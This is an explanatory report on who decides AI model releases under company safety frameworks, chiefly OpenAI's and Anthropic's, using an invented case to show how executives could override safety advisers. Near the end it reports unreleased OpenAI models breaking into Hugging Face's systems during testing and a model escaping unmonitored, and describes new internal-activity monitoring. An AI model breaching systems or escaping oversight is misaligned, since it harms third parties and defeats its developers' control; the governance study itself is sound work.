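# Executive discretion over the release of AI models under company safety frameworks

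## Safety frameworks and the people who decide under them

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out how it will test its models for dangerous abilities, what protections it will add when it finds them, and when it will hold a model back. Most of the companies that publish one build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, such as OpenAI's GPT series (the models behind ChatGPT) and Anthropic's Claude. The frameworks address extreme harms. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI deals with lesser harms by other means.

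Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework, and xAI a Risk Management Framework, but the contents overlap a good deal. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the frameworks of twelve companies. Nine of the twelve describe capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company must strengthen its protections or stop. Nine give conditions for stopping a release, and eight give conditions for stopping development. All twelve provide in some way for accountability. Companies wrote the first frameworks voluntarily, and Anthropic (2026) still describes its policy as voluntary, though California law now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

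### One model, from evaluation to release

OpenAI's framework lists the steps in order, and Astra, a model the company was preparing in the summer of 2026, shows how some of them work in practice.

OpenAI's staff first run automated tests on every model the framework covers, having decided in advance which scores would suggest that a model has crossed a threshold. If the results leave doubt, the company can order what it calls deep dives, which are red-teaming (attempts by experts to provoke the model into dangerous behaviour), laboratory studies and tests by outside organisations. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best available tools attached, because they want to know what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since somebody may later find a better way to draw them out.

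OpenAI then compares the results with its thresholds. The results go in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if, for example, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

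Scores alone do not determine whether a model has reached a risk threshold. OpenAI also allows for "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and it needed such judgment for Astra. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded in August that it could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI called this assessment preliminary, and it was weaker than a finding that Astra had reached Critical. The distinction matters because the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model that reaches Critical in cybersecurity until it has specified safeguards that would meet the standard for that level. In August, OpenAI instead paused the Astra work that fell short of its stricter security requirements, continued evaluating the model, and planned for government agencies and independent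 safety organisations to test it before release.

Choosing safeguards is closer to ordinary engineering. For each way the harm might happen, OpenAI staff pick a safeguard, a method of measuring how well it works, and a level of performance that counts as good enough. They treat harm by a malicious user separately from harm by a misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions. To stop a malicious user, OpenAI can train the model to refuse, monitor what people ask for, or give the riskiest abilities only to customers it has vetted. To contain a misaligned model, it can restrict the model's tools and permissions and monitor how the model uses the rest. Staff record all of this in a second document, the Safeguards Report.

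Residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are applied, is the hardest part of the process to define precisely. SAG has to judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI attaches no number to the phrase, and METR observed in an earlier edition of its comparison that there is no agreed way to determine an acceptable level of risk. SAG also considers marginal risk, which is how much the model adds to the danger that rivals' models already pose. It can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones or different conditions of release.

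SAG sends its recommendation to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person makes the final decision on whether to release the model and accepts any residual risk. For major releases, OpenAI then publishes the scope of its testing, the results in each tracked category and the reasons for its decision, with redactions where it sees a need to protect safety or intellectual property.

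OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages: research in sealed-off environments, internal deployment (in which employees use the model for practical work) and external deployment, or release. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. OpenAI held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it wanted more time to meet its safety standards.

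Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all of its released models and some that it uses only internally. When it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis. In-house experts draft the Risk Report, colleagues check it for flaws, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) approve it. The same two people also make what the policy calls the "ultimate determination" on any release or development plans that follow from the report. The report must explain whether the company believes that the benefits of its models justify the remaining risks, whereas OpenAI's wording concerns whether safeguards have reduced the risk far enough.

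### The roles

Several kinds of people take part in this process, and they differ in what they can do about a release they think unsafe.

Evaluation staff produce the evidence. Any employee at either company can also report a suspected breach of the framework, but neither document gives employees a vote on release. Internal advisers, such as the members of SAG, read the evidence and make a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership appoints SAG's members for one-year terms and also appoints its chair, who makes the final decision within the group.

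The chief executive runs the company and answers for its products, revenue and staff. At OpenAI, the chief executive, Sam Altman, also makes the final decision under the safety framework. At Anthropic, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, shares that decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), a staff member responsible for carrying out the safety policy. The RSO interprets the policy where it is unclear, proposes changes to it, approves development and release decisions, and receives reports of noncompliance.

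The board of directors appoints the chief executive, approves the largest decisions, oversees how managers run the company, and can replace the chief executive if it loses confidence. But directors meet at intervals, while the chief executive makes decisions every day, and most of what directors know about a particular model comes from the managers they are supposed to oversee. A board may therefore have great formal power over a release and still play little part in it.

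The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit parent of OpenAI's business, has a board committee called the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The SSC can review release decisions and require reports from the company's leadership, and the board can reverse a decision. Anthropic has no nonprofit parent, but it has a Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and have a say in electing its board. Anthropic's board and the trust usually learn of a decision after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) have made it. The board and the trust must explicitly approve a decision to go ahead only when an argument from marginal risk plays a major role in it.

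Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which in US law is a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a stated public purpose. Directors of an ordinary company must generally run it in the interest of its shareholders. In Delaware, where many large US companies register, directors of a public benefit corporation must balance that interest against the stated purpose and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. This gives the board firmer legal ground for holding back a profitable model, but it does not require the board to hold back any particular model or specify who inside the company decides on releases. It may soon be harder for Anthropic's board to balance these interests, because the company began presenting a planned public share offering to investors on 10 November 2026, according to its *Announcements*.

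### How the frameworks began

METR introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one on 19 September that year. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes that first version as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk below acceptable levels.

OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, a month after its board had dismissed Altman, who returned within days. OpenAI (2023) graded the risk from each model as low, medium, high or critical, first without safeguards and then with them. The company could release a model only if the grade with safeguards was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that grade was high or below. Decisions were made in much the same way as under the later version. A Preparedness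 team tested the models and wrote monthly reports, SAG advised, the chief executive or a designate decided, and the board could reverse the decision. OpenAI added that its leadership could also act without SAG, so that the advisers could not "filibuster". The Star highlighted the board's power in its headline, *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions*.

When OpenAI revised the document in April 2025, it kept the chain of decision-making but changed the rule for release. It dropped the low and medium grades. It also stopped repeating the capability tests on the model with its safeguards switched on, a method it now called flawed, and undertook to examine each safeguard separately. The new approach to testing has a sound technical basis, because a model that refuses during a test may still comply after someone spends weeks trying to get around its safeguards. The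 drawback is that release now depends on a judgement that the safeguards are sufficient, rather than on a grade on a published scale. The significance of this change can be overstated, since people at OpenAI assigned the grades too, and in 2023 the company described its thresholds as speculative.

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. By METR's count, twelve had published one by December 2025.

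The companies have also kept revising their frameworks. Anthropic had reached its ninth version by July 2026. Its February 2026 revision separated the measures it would take whatever its rivals did from those it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic said it could not commit to the industry-wide measures on its own, because if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI was rewriting its framework again in August 2026 as its models approached or crossed thresholds it first set out in 2023.

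Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of losing control of a model depends in part on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". A safety framework falls between the two. It limits what the company may release and names who judges whether a model is within that limit. At OpenAI this is the chief executive, and at Anthropic it is the chief executive and one other officer. These executives have to take account of test results and written advice, and they later face some public scrutiny. But they also decide how much risk is acceptable, so it is unclear how far the limit binds them.

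## The separate powers that make up executive discretion

If a company's own safety advisers think a model is unsafe, an executive who wants to release it anyway can reject their advice, decide before it arrives, conclude that the model is less dangerous than it looks, or change the rules. Safety frameworks usually cover these powers in separate clauses, and a company can give its chief executive one without another. Seven such powers matter for release decisions.

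Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, sorted the clauses of OpenAI's framework by how strongly each one pushes somebody towards an action, on a scale from allowing it, through encouraging and requesting it, to demanding it. On their reading, the framework allows the chief executive to act without the advisers and to reject their recommendations. It requests that the chief executive appoint the advisers and fund the work, and it refuses the advisers any power to block a decision.

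They also concluded that OpenAI's framework demands nothing. They define a demand as something nobody can work around, and they stress that the framework is only a PDF file, so it is hard to see how any written policy could demand anything. The conclusion therefore tells us little about OpenAI in particular. Their distinction between permissions and stronger clauses is more useful, because a company cannot violate a permission.

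### An invented case

Suppose that a company called Harrow plans to launch a model, Harrow-4, in a week. Under Harrow's framework, a model with dangerous hacking abilities can't be released until it has safeguards that "sufficiently reduce" the risk of severe harm. Harrow's staff test for these abilities by giving a model 40 hacking tasks. They decided in advance that a score of 20 would suggest that a model had crossed the threshold for dangerous abilities, which the framework describes in words. OpenAI calls a preset score of this kind an "indicative threshold".

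Harrow-4 solves 21 tasks. Harrow's advisory panel of senior staff finds the safeguards insufficient because testers got around the model's refusals within two days. Last month, a rival released a similar model with weaker safeguards. Harrow's chief executive wants to keep the launch date.

### The seven powers

The final decision right is the authority to decide whether to release the model after everyone else has given their views. Somebody has to hold it, and Harrow's chief executive would hold it even if he always agreed with the panel. It usually includes the authority to accept residual risk. For example, the panel might report that the safeguards are insufficient but make no recommendation about the launch, because it considers weighing danger against benefit the chief executive's job. If he then accepts the risk and approves the launch, he has used only the final decision right, since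 nobody advised him against it.

A chief executive overrides the panel by acting against its recommendation, for example by launching a model when the panel has advised a month's delay. A company could grant the final decision right without the power to override, by letting the chief executive turn down releases that the panel supports but not approve releases that it opposes. OpenAI grants both powers, since its leadership "can approve or reject" what the advisers recommend.

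The chief executive could also approve the launch without waiting for the panel's advice. He would then have no recommendation to override, and the company would have no adverse finding on file. This power stops advisers from blocking a release by delaying their advice, but a deadline or a faster review would do the same while leaving him less discretion. OpenAI has both this power and a fast track for risks that develop quickly.

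An executive with the power to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold can decide whether the rule applies. Harrow's chief executive might point out that solutions to four of the 21 tasks had appeared online, so the model may have remembered them. Excluding those four leaves 17, which is below the indicative level. If Harrow-4 has not crossed the threshold, the framework requires no special safeguards and the panel's objection no longer matters.

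This argument might be sound. Test scores do need interpretation, and a company can use its judgement to be more cautious as well as less. OpenAI's 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal obligations, reports that the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. But an outsider who sees only the conclusion cannot tell whether the company read the evidence carefully or chose the reading that suited it.

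The same power covers whether safeguards are good enough. Harrow's chief executive could accept the score of 21 and still declare the safeguards sufficient, arguing that few attackers would persist for two days. He would be overriding the panel only if the framework assigns that judgement to the panel rather than to him.

The wording of real frameworks leaves a lot of room for such judgements. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, typically because they used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining what would meet those terms.

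A company that lowers its requirements because a rival has done so first admits that its own model is dangerous. Harrow's chief executive concedes that Harrow-4 has crossed the threshold and that its safeguards would normally be inadequate. He then argues that the marginal risk of releasing it is small because attackers can already use the rival's model. The general rule stays in place, and Harrow applies a lower standard to this case under an exception already in its framework. OpenAI's version of the exception requires the company to acknowledge the change publicly and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Stelling and colleagues report that Google DeepMind added a similar exception in version 3.0 of its framework. They also describe the main worry about such clauses, which is that when companies measure themselves against one another, one company's lower standard lowers the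 baseline for the rest.

Amending the framework changes the standard for later models too. Harrow could raise the indicative level from 20 tasks to 25, or replace "sufficiently reduce" with "take reasonable steps to reduce", and then release Harrow-4 in compliance. At OpenAI, the chief executive decides on proposed framework changes after hearing from the advisers, as with release decisions. At Anthropic, the board must approve changes in consultation with the company's trust.

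Finally, the power to appoint and fund the advisers shapes the advice itself. It works more slowly, but a chief executive who has it may never need to override anyone. Suppose the panel chair's term ends this week and the new chair thinks two days of resistance is enough, so the panel now finds the safeguards sufficient. Or suppose the chief executive turned down a request to pay for outside testers six months ago, so nobody discovered the weakness. In both cases Harrow-4 is released with the panel's approval. This needn't involve bad faith, because somebody has to choose the advisers and set their budget, and a chief executive who picks people for their expertise may still end up with people who think as he does.

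The table below shows how each power, used alone, could get Harrow-4 released. In each case, Harrow publishes its framework and a summary of its test results but keeps the panel's advice private.

| Power | How Harrow-4 gets released | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision right | The panel finds the safeguards insufficient but makes no recommendation. The chief executive accepts the residual risk. | The release and the score of 21. |
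| Override | The panel recommends a delay. The chief executive rejects the recommendation. | The release and the score of 21, plus the disagreement if someone leaks it. |
| Deciding without advice | The chief executive approves the launch before the panel reports. | The release and the score of 21. Even a leak would reveal no objection from the panel. |
| Judging thresholds and safeguards | The chief executive discounts four tasks and concludes that the model is below the threshold. | A statement that the model has not crossed the threshold, with a score of 21 or 17 depending on what Harrow publishes. |
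| Lowering requirements because rivals have | The chief executive cites the rival's model and accepts weaker safeguards. | A public acknowledgement, if the framework requires one. |
| Amending the framework | Harrow raises the indicative level to 25 before the launch. | A new framework and a score that complies with it. The old version reveals the change. |
| Appointing and funding the advisers | A new chair leads the panel to find the safeguards sufficient. | A release that the company can describe as approved by its safety panel. |

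In practice, a chief executive would probably use several of these powers at once. For example, the rival's launch might make him more willing to discount the four tasks, even if he never mentions the rival. Someone who investigated the release afterwards could find it hard to tell which power he had used.

### Breaking, interpreting and changing a rule

Harrow would break its own rule if it released Harrow-4 while accepting that the model had crossed the threshold, that the safeguards were insufficient and that no exception applied. Anyone who obtained the internal papers could compare them with the framework and point to the contradiction.

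If the chief executive interprets the rule generously, outsiders will find no contradiction between the rule and his decision. To prove a breach, an outsider has to show that the facts fall under the words of the rule. When the rule depends on a word like "sufficiently", and the person applying it also wants to launch, the outsider has to show that his judgement was unreasonable. That is much harder than showing that it was mistaken, especially for someone who has seen only a summary of the evidence. Generous interpretation is easiest close to the threshold, where honest evaluators would disagree anyway. It would have been harder to defend if Harrow-4 had solved 39 tasks, because four leaked solutions would not explain that score.

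A clause on residual risk can make it unclear whether a company has breached its framework. OpenAI's framework requires sufficient safeguards before release but also lets the company's leadership accept "any residual risks". It does not specify what follows if leadership accepts a risk that the advisers think is too large. Readers could reasonably call that either a breach or an authorised decision.

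Other clauses are so loose that a company hardly needs to interpret them. For example, a company that says it "may" bring in outside testers can comply without doing so. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as serious as pausing development. They also found that xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places between the February and August 2025 versions of its framework.

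Changing the rule before the release has a similar effect. An outsider who checks Harrow-4 against the current framework finds a score of 21 and a limit of 25, and concludes that Harrow complied. The outsider needs the earlier version, and a reason to compare the two, to discover that the limit changed. OpenAI replaced its "medium risk" ceiling in April 2025 (Fortune, 2025), so no later release could break the old limit.

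Companies' explanations of their revisions often omit such changes or describe them only vaguely. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of safety frameworks and compared the material changes with what each company had published about the revision. The companies' accounts did not clearly identify 64% of the changes, and did not mention 30% even in general terms. Three quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies left 70% of weakenings unannounced, compared with 52% of strengthenings. In nine cases, a company changed the text of a file but kept the same web address or version label.

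The exact percentages warrant some caution because an AI model did the first round of coding, no human other than Zhu coded the changes, and changes that both strengthened and weakened a framework counted as weakenings. An unannounced change is also not necessarily secret, since anyone who kept the old version can compare it with the new one. Zhu notes that Anthropic has made this easy by publishing a marked-up comparison with every revision since version 2.2.

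Changing a rule is not in itself evidence of bad faith, since companies are still learning about the technology their rules cover. Amending a rule can be more candid than interpreting it. In July 2026 Anthropic amended its threshold for automated AI research to specify that a steady overall pace of progress would not count as crossing it, even if progress would have been much slower without AI tools. It could have read the old wording that way without telling anyone. The timing of a change gives some indication of whether it was made in good faith. Stelling and colleagues suggest that unexplained changes matter more when they come close to a high-stakes release, and Harrow's new limit would look very different if the company had adopted it a year before anyone tested Harrow-4.

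### Checks before and after release

A company can place a check on any of these powers. Some checks take effect before the model is released, and others only afterward.

Advice comes first, and it cannot stop a release by itself. Harrow's panel has given its finding, but the chief executive can ignore it. He must still hear the objection, and if the company keeps proper records, he cannot later claim that nobody raised it.

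Joint approval means that two people or bodies must both agree before a release. If Harrow-4 also needed a safety officer's signature, the officer could hold up the launch by not signing. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) share decisions this way. How much protection this offers depends a good deal on who appoints the second person and who can dismiss them.

When someone holds a veto, the release goes ahead unless they object, so they have to learn of the decision in time and know enough to object. If a committee of Harrow's board has a veto but hears about the launch an hour beforehand, it is unlikely to use it. Stelling and colleagues read the twelve frameworks and found that it is also often unclear who has a veto.

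Notice is a duty to tell somebody about a decision, either before or after the launch. Early notice gives a board time to ask questions or use a veto, while late notice only helps it hold the chief executive to account.

Review goes further, because the reviewer can demand the documents and question the reasoning. Harrow's board committee might ask why four tasks did not count and who had checked that the solutions were online. A review after the release does little about Harrow-4, but it may improve the next decision, because a chief executive who expects such questions has a reason to prepare good answers.

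Reversal is the power to undo a decision. OpenAI's board has this power. Reversal amounts to a veto if the board acts before the launch, but it is a weaker remedy afterward. Harrow can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot undo any attacks that users have already carried out with it. If Harrow has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it cannot get the copies back.

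A check on one power may also not limit another. Suppose Harrow's board must approve every override. The chief executive can avoid asking for approval by concluding that Harrow-4 never crossed the threshold, which leaves the panel with nothing to object to. Anthropic's policy has a similar gap. Its board and trust must approve a decision in which marginal risk "plays a major role", but the policy leaves questions of interpretation to the RSO, one of the two officers the requirement is meant to constrain.

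Checks on amendments can also come late. OpenAI commits to publishing a changelog, with its reasons, within 30 days of any material update to its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Under the same rule, Harrow could raise its limit on Monday, release Harrow-4 on Friday and not explain the change until more than three weeks later.

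## OpenAI: advisers recommend, the chief executive decides

OpenAI published Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. It includes all seven of the powers described above, most of them in Appendix B, a single page on decision-making. The main text gives a different impression because it assigns much of the work and a few of the decisions to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG).

### What the advisers decide

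SAG's role begins before testing, when it approves the threat models, which are OpenAI's accounts of how a particular ability could lead to severe harm. These accounts shape what the testers look for. SAG also makes "the final determination" when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, but it covers an incremental update only if the model's abilities have grown unexpectedly. A model outside the framework needs neither a report nor a recommendation.

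For a covered model, SAG first receives the Capabilities Report. It can then find that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend safeguards, find that it has not and recommend no further action, or ask for deeper tests. The framework mentions the second option only for models that scored below the indicative thresholds. On a strict reading, SAG therefore cannot clear a model that scored above an indicative threshold without gathering more evidence. Under that reading, Harrow's chief executive could not have dismissed four hacking tasks on his own reasoning. But OpenAI says the options "can include" these three, and it allows for holistic judgement elsewhere, so it could defend clearing such a model without more evidence.

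If the model has crossed a threshold, SAG also needs the Safeguards Report, which should estimate the residual risk and note any limitations in the evidence. SAG can then recommend release, ask for further tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones or different conditions of release. The listed options do not include simply advising OpenAI against release, although finding the safeguards insufficient has the same effect until somebody improves them or overrules SAG. OpenAI also expects SAG to "strive" to make its recommendations as targeted and undisruptive as possible while still mitigating the risk. Because the recommendations must still mitigate the risk, SAG need not soften its view of the danger, but a member who wants a long delay starts at a disadvantage.

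AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from a site that follows AI companies' safety practices, judged Version 2 clearly better than its predecessor but not much of a commitment. It argued that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify the level of assurance OpenAI must reach. Appendix C supports this complaint. It lists dozens of possible safeguards and ways to test them, but OpenAI warns there against treating the examples as a checklist for any launch. Two SAG members could therefore agree on every fact in a Safeguards Report and still disagree about whether the model is ready.

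### What the chief executive decides

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) sends its guidance to chief executive Sam Altman, or someone he designates, "for final decisions", according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post announcing version 2 of the framework. Version 2 does not require him to answer SAG's objections in writing or to tell the board before rejecting them.

Appendix B describes the chief executive's decisions as "informed by SAG's recommendations", but it also lets him decide without SAG's participation. He can do this in any case, not only in an emergency. The framework has a separate fast track for emergencies, under which SAG reviews a report urgently and its chair coordinates with leadership on an immediate response.

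The chief executive also appoints the chair of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), so his choice of chair can determine what SAG recommends when its members disagree. OpenAI expects the role of chair to rotate and wants SAG to bring together different perspectives, but Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework sets no minimum number of members and does not protect a member from removal before the one-year term ends. The members are OpenAI leaders with other jobs at the company, which presumably makes them well informed and also gives them reasons to stay on good terms with the chief executive.

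Under Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, the chief executive has both the power and the responsibility to resource the framework, including paying for additional work on safeguards where necessary. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can recommend longer-term investments to prepare for future models. But the framework guarantees no budget, and leadership decides what is necessary.

Some provisions make it harder to override SAG quietly. OpenAI promises to document SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of the test results and SAG's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. They can then compare the advice with what the company did. This could be a stronger check than it looks, because the employees most likely to ask are those who understand the evidence. The check fails when leadership decides without SAG, because there is then no recommendation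 to request. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish its reasons, but it does not promise to publish what SAG advised.

The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review a decision, and the full board can reverse it. But Version 2 does not require OpenAI to delay a release until the committee finishes a review, and it sets no deadline for telling the committee about an override.

### Lower safeguards because of a rival

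Before OpenAI can lower its requirements because of a rival, it must "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a model with High or Critical ability without comparable safeguards. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, assess that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

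The condition on overall risk is less strict than it sounds because the baseline is a world in which the rival's model already exists. If attackers can use that model, OpenAI's may add little to the overall risk, even if the same model would have been unacceptable had OpenAI built it first. OpenAI makes the assessment itself, and since the clause names no other decision-maker, the chief executive makes the final decision.

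Outsiders can check the other two conditions more easily. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival does limit OpenAI, but how strict it is depends on the least careful developer with a model at that level. If that developer has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could meet the requirement with weak ones, and the only remaining limit would be its own assessment of the overall risk.

Rivals' models can also influence a decision without this clause. When SAG makes its ordinary assessment of whether safeguards are sufficient, it must consider the baseline risk from models that other companies have released, and the framework attaches none of the three conditions to that step. In principle, the exception changes the level of protection that OpenAI requires, whereas the ordinary assessment determines whether a given release meets that level. But "sufficiently minimize" has no fixed level,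 so OpenAI could reach much the same result by either route, and only the exception requires a public acknowledgement.

### Whether the framework permits a dangerous release

Coggins and colleagues concluded in September 2025 that Version 2 allows OpenAI's chief executive to deploy models with more dangerous abilities, "especially if other developers do so". They used affordance theory, which studies how an object's design makes some actions easier than others. They treated the framework as such an object and coded each clause's effect on OpenAI's leadership, SAG and the SSC on a scale from "allow" to "demand".

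| Clause in Version 2 | How Coggins and colleagues coded it |
|---|---|
| Leadership appoints SAG and its chair | Requests that the chief executive alone determine who carries out risk evaluations |
| Leadership resources the framework | Requests that the chief executive alone determine the level of resources |
| Leadership can approve or reject SAG's recommendations | Allows the chief executive to reject safety advice, and requests that he account for it to the SSC |
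| Leadership can decide without SAG | Allows the chief executive to bypass risk evaluations, and refuses SAG the power to block him |
| The SSC can review decisions and require reports | Requests oversight |
| The board may reverse a decision where necessary | Requests intervention when the situation calls for it |

Some of these codings go beyond what the clauses say. SAG reviews evaluations but does not run them, so choosing its members is not the same as choosing who runs the tests. Nor does the power to decide without SAG include a power to skip testing. Version 2 separately provides that every covered model goes through the automated tests before release, so a chief executive who ignored SAG would still have the results. The coding is also inconsistent. The board "may" reverse a decision and leadership "can" reject advice, yet the first is coded as a request and the second as a permission.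 The words "where necessary" could justify the difference, since they suggest that the board ought to act in some cases, but another coder might well have chosen differently.

OpenAI's framework commits the company not to deploy a High model until the risks are "sufficiently minimized," and it also gives leadership the authority to accept residual risk. There are two ways to read how these provisions fit together, and the paper's central finding depends on which reading is correct.

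On the first reading, the undertaking is a prohibition that binds the chief executive. SAG is responsible for assessing whether the safeguards are sufficient, so if SAG finds them insufficient, OpenAI has not met the condition and cannot release the model. The chief executive's authority to accept "any residual risks" then covers only the risk that remains after SAG has found the safeguards sufficient. He could still reject SAG's advice in other cases, for example by holding back a model that SAG had cleared.

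On the second reading, SAG's finding is evidence for leadership to weigh, because the "all final decisions" that Appendix B gives leadership include whether the safeguards are sufficient. Altman could then release a model after an adverse finding without breaking the rule, since he would be disagreeing with his advisers about whether OpenAI had met the condition.

The second reading fits the text better. OpenAI treats all of SAG's findings as recommendations, including the finding that safeguards have failed, and it puts no limit on leadership's right to reject them. The provision for decisions without SAG also supports this reading, because someone must still judge whether the safeguards are sufficient, and only leadership could do so.

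Even on this reading, a chief executive who privately believed that the safeguards were insufficient and released the model anyway would violate the undertaking. Coggins and colleagues are right that nobody below the board can stop him, but they go too far if they mean that the framework allows him to release a model he knows to be unsafe. Their summary of the exception for rivals' models also makes it sound looser than it is, although they quote its three conditions in an endnote. The practical difference between their view and this one may be small, since an outsider could rarely show what the chief executive believed.

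Their other main findings have less to do with the chief executive's powers. They compared the framework with a catalogue of 24 kinds of AI risk and found that it prioritises only three areas for evaluation, as OpenAI openly states. Version 2 sets no conditions on release for any other risk, including persuasion, which OpenAI removed from the framework in 2025. They also argue that by deleting the low and medium grades, OpenAI "encourages" the deployment of models with Medium abilities. This is doubtful because the 2023 version already permitted such releases, as MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023) reported.

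Altman had already left the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) when they published their account, which said that he co-led it and so would have made him one of the people overseeing his own decisions. They cited OpenAI's announcement of May 2024, which listed him among four directors leading the committee. Other executives were also members then, including the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the head of security, Matt Knight (Carrier Management, 2024). In September 2024, according to Peters, in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*, OpenAI turned the SSC into an "independent Board oversight committee" with the authority to delay launches. Altman left the committee as part of that change. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, now chairs it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's nonprofit control, quotes his court testimony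 that the committee has twice formally requested a delay.

The correction weakens their objection but does not remove it. When they wrote, Altman still sat on the full board, which can reverse his decisions under Version 2. They also worry about relying on one person's judgement at all, and add the unusual argument that a sufficiently persuasive AI model might influence it. A committee could be persuaded too, though perhaps less easily if its members took advice from different sources.

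### The dispute over the Preparedness team

SAG depends on the reports it receives, and in August 2026 OpenAI and the Financial Times disagreed about whether the team that produces them still existed. The newspaper reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and given responsibility for areas such as biological and cyber risk to senior staff in existing teams. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

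OpenAI did not dispute that separate senior people were now responsible for the different risks. The two accounts differ only on whether those people, who share a boss, still make up a team. Constantin's original article is not independent confirmation, because it relied on the Financial Times report and her outlet acknowledged that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when OpenAI issued the denial.

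The argument came after a wider reorganisation. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a Turkish newspaper report from July, said that the safety leader Johannes Heidecke had left and Jain had taken over in the interim. OpenAI placed the safety department under Mia Glaese, whose job covers both research and safety, and kept the post of Head of Preparedness. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that the merger would give safety engineers a say much earlier in model development and launch decisions. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) noted that the Financial Times had also reported the recent departures of the ethics chief, Chloe Bakalar, and the chief futurist, Joshua Achiam.

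Chen's argument is reasonable, since a safety problem is easier to fix during training than in the week before a launch. But people who assess a model may find it harder to report bad news when the executive above them is also responsible for research. Constantin worried that no single team now had a complete view. SAG should still have one if it continues to receive full reports on all three areas.

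Whichever account is right, OpenAI did not need to amend its framework to make these changes. Version 2 requires the tests and reports but, unlike the 2023 version, gives no role to a team of that name. The chief executive can therefore rearrange the people who do this work, or let his deputies do so, and still comply fully.

### The rule in force

OpenAI announced the rewrite of its framework on 18 August 2026, citing other concerns along with the early evidence about Astra. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) described an incident in which unreleased OpenAI models had, during testing, broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI believed the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer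 fitted the systems the company was building.

OpenAI changed its practice without waiting for the new text. According to Constantin, it made a new form of monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its most capable models. The monitoring checks a model's internal activity as it produces each token, or fragment of text, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. It adds about 20% to the computing cost. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because, in Pachocki's account, the company had underestimated it. Executives can add precautions at their discretion faster than through a formal amendment, but they can usually withdraw them at their discretion too.

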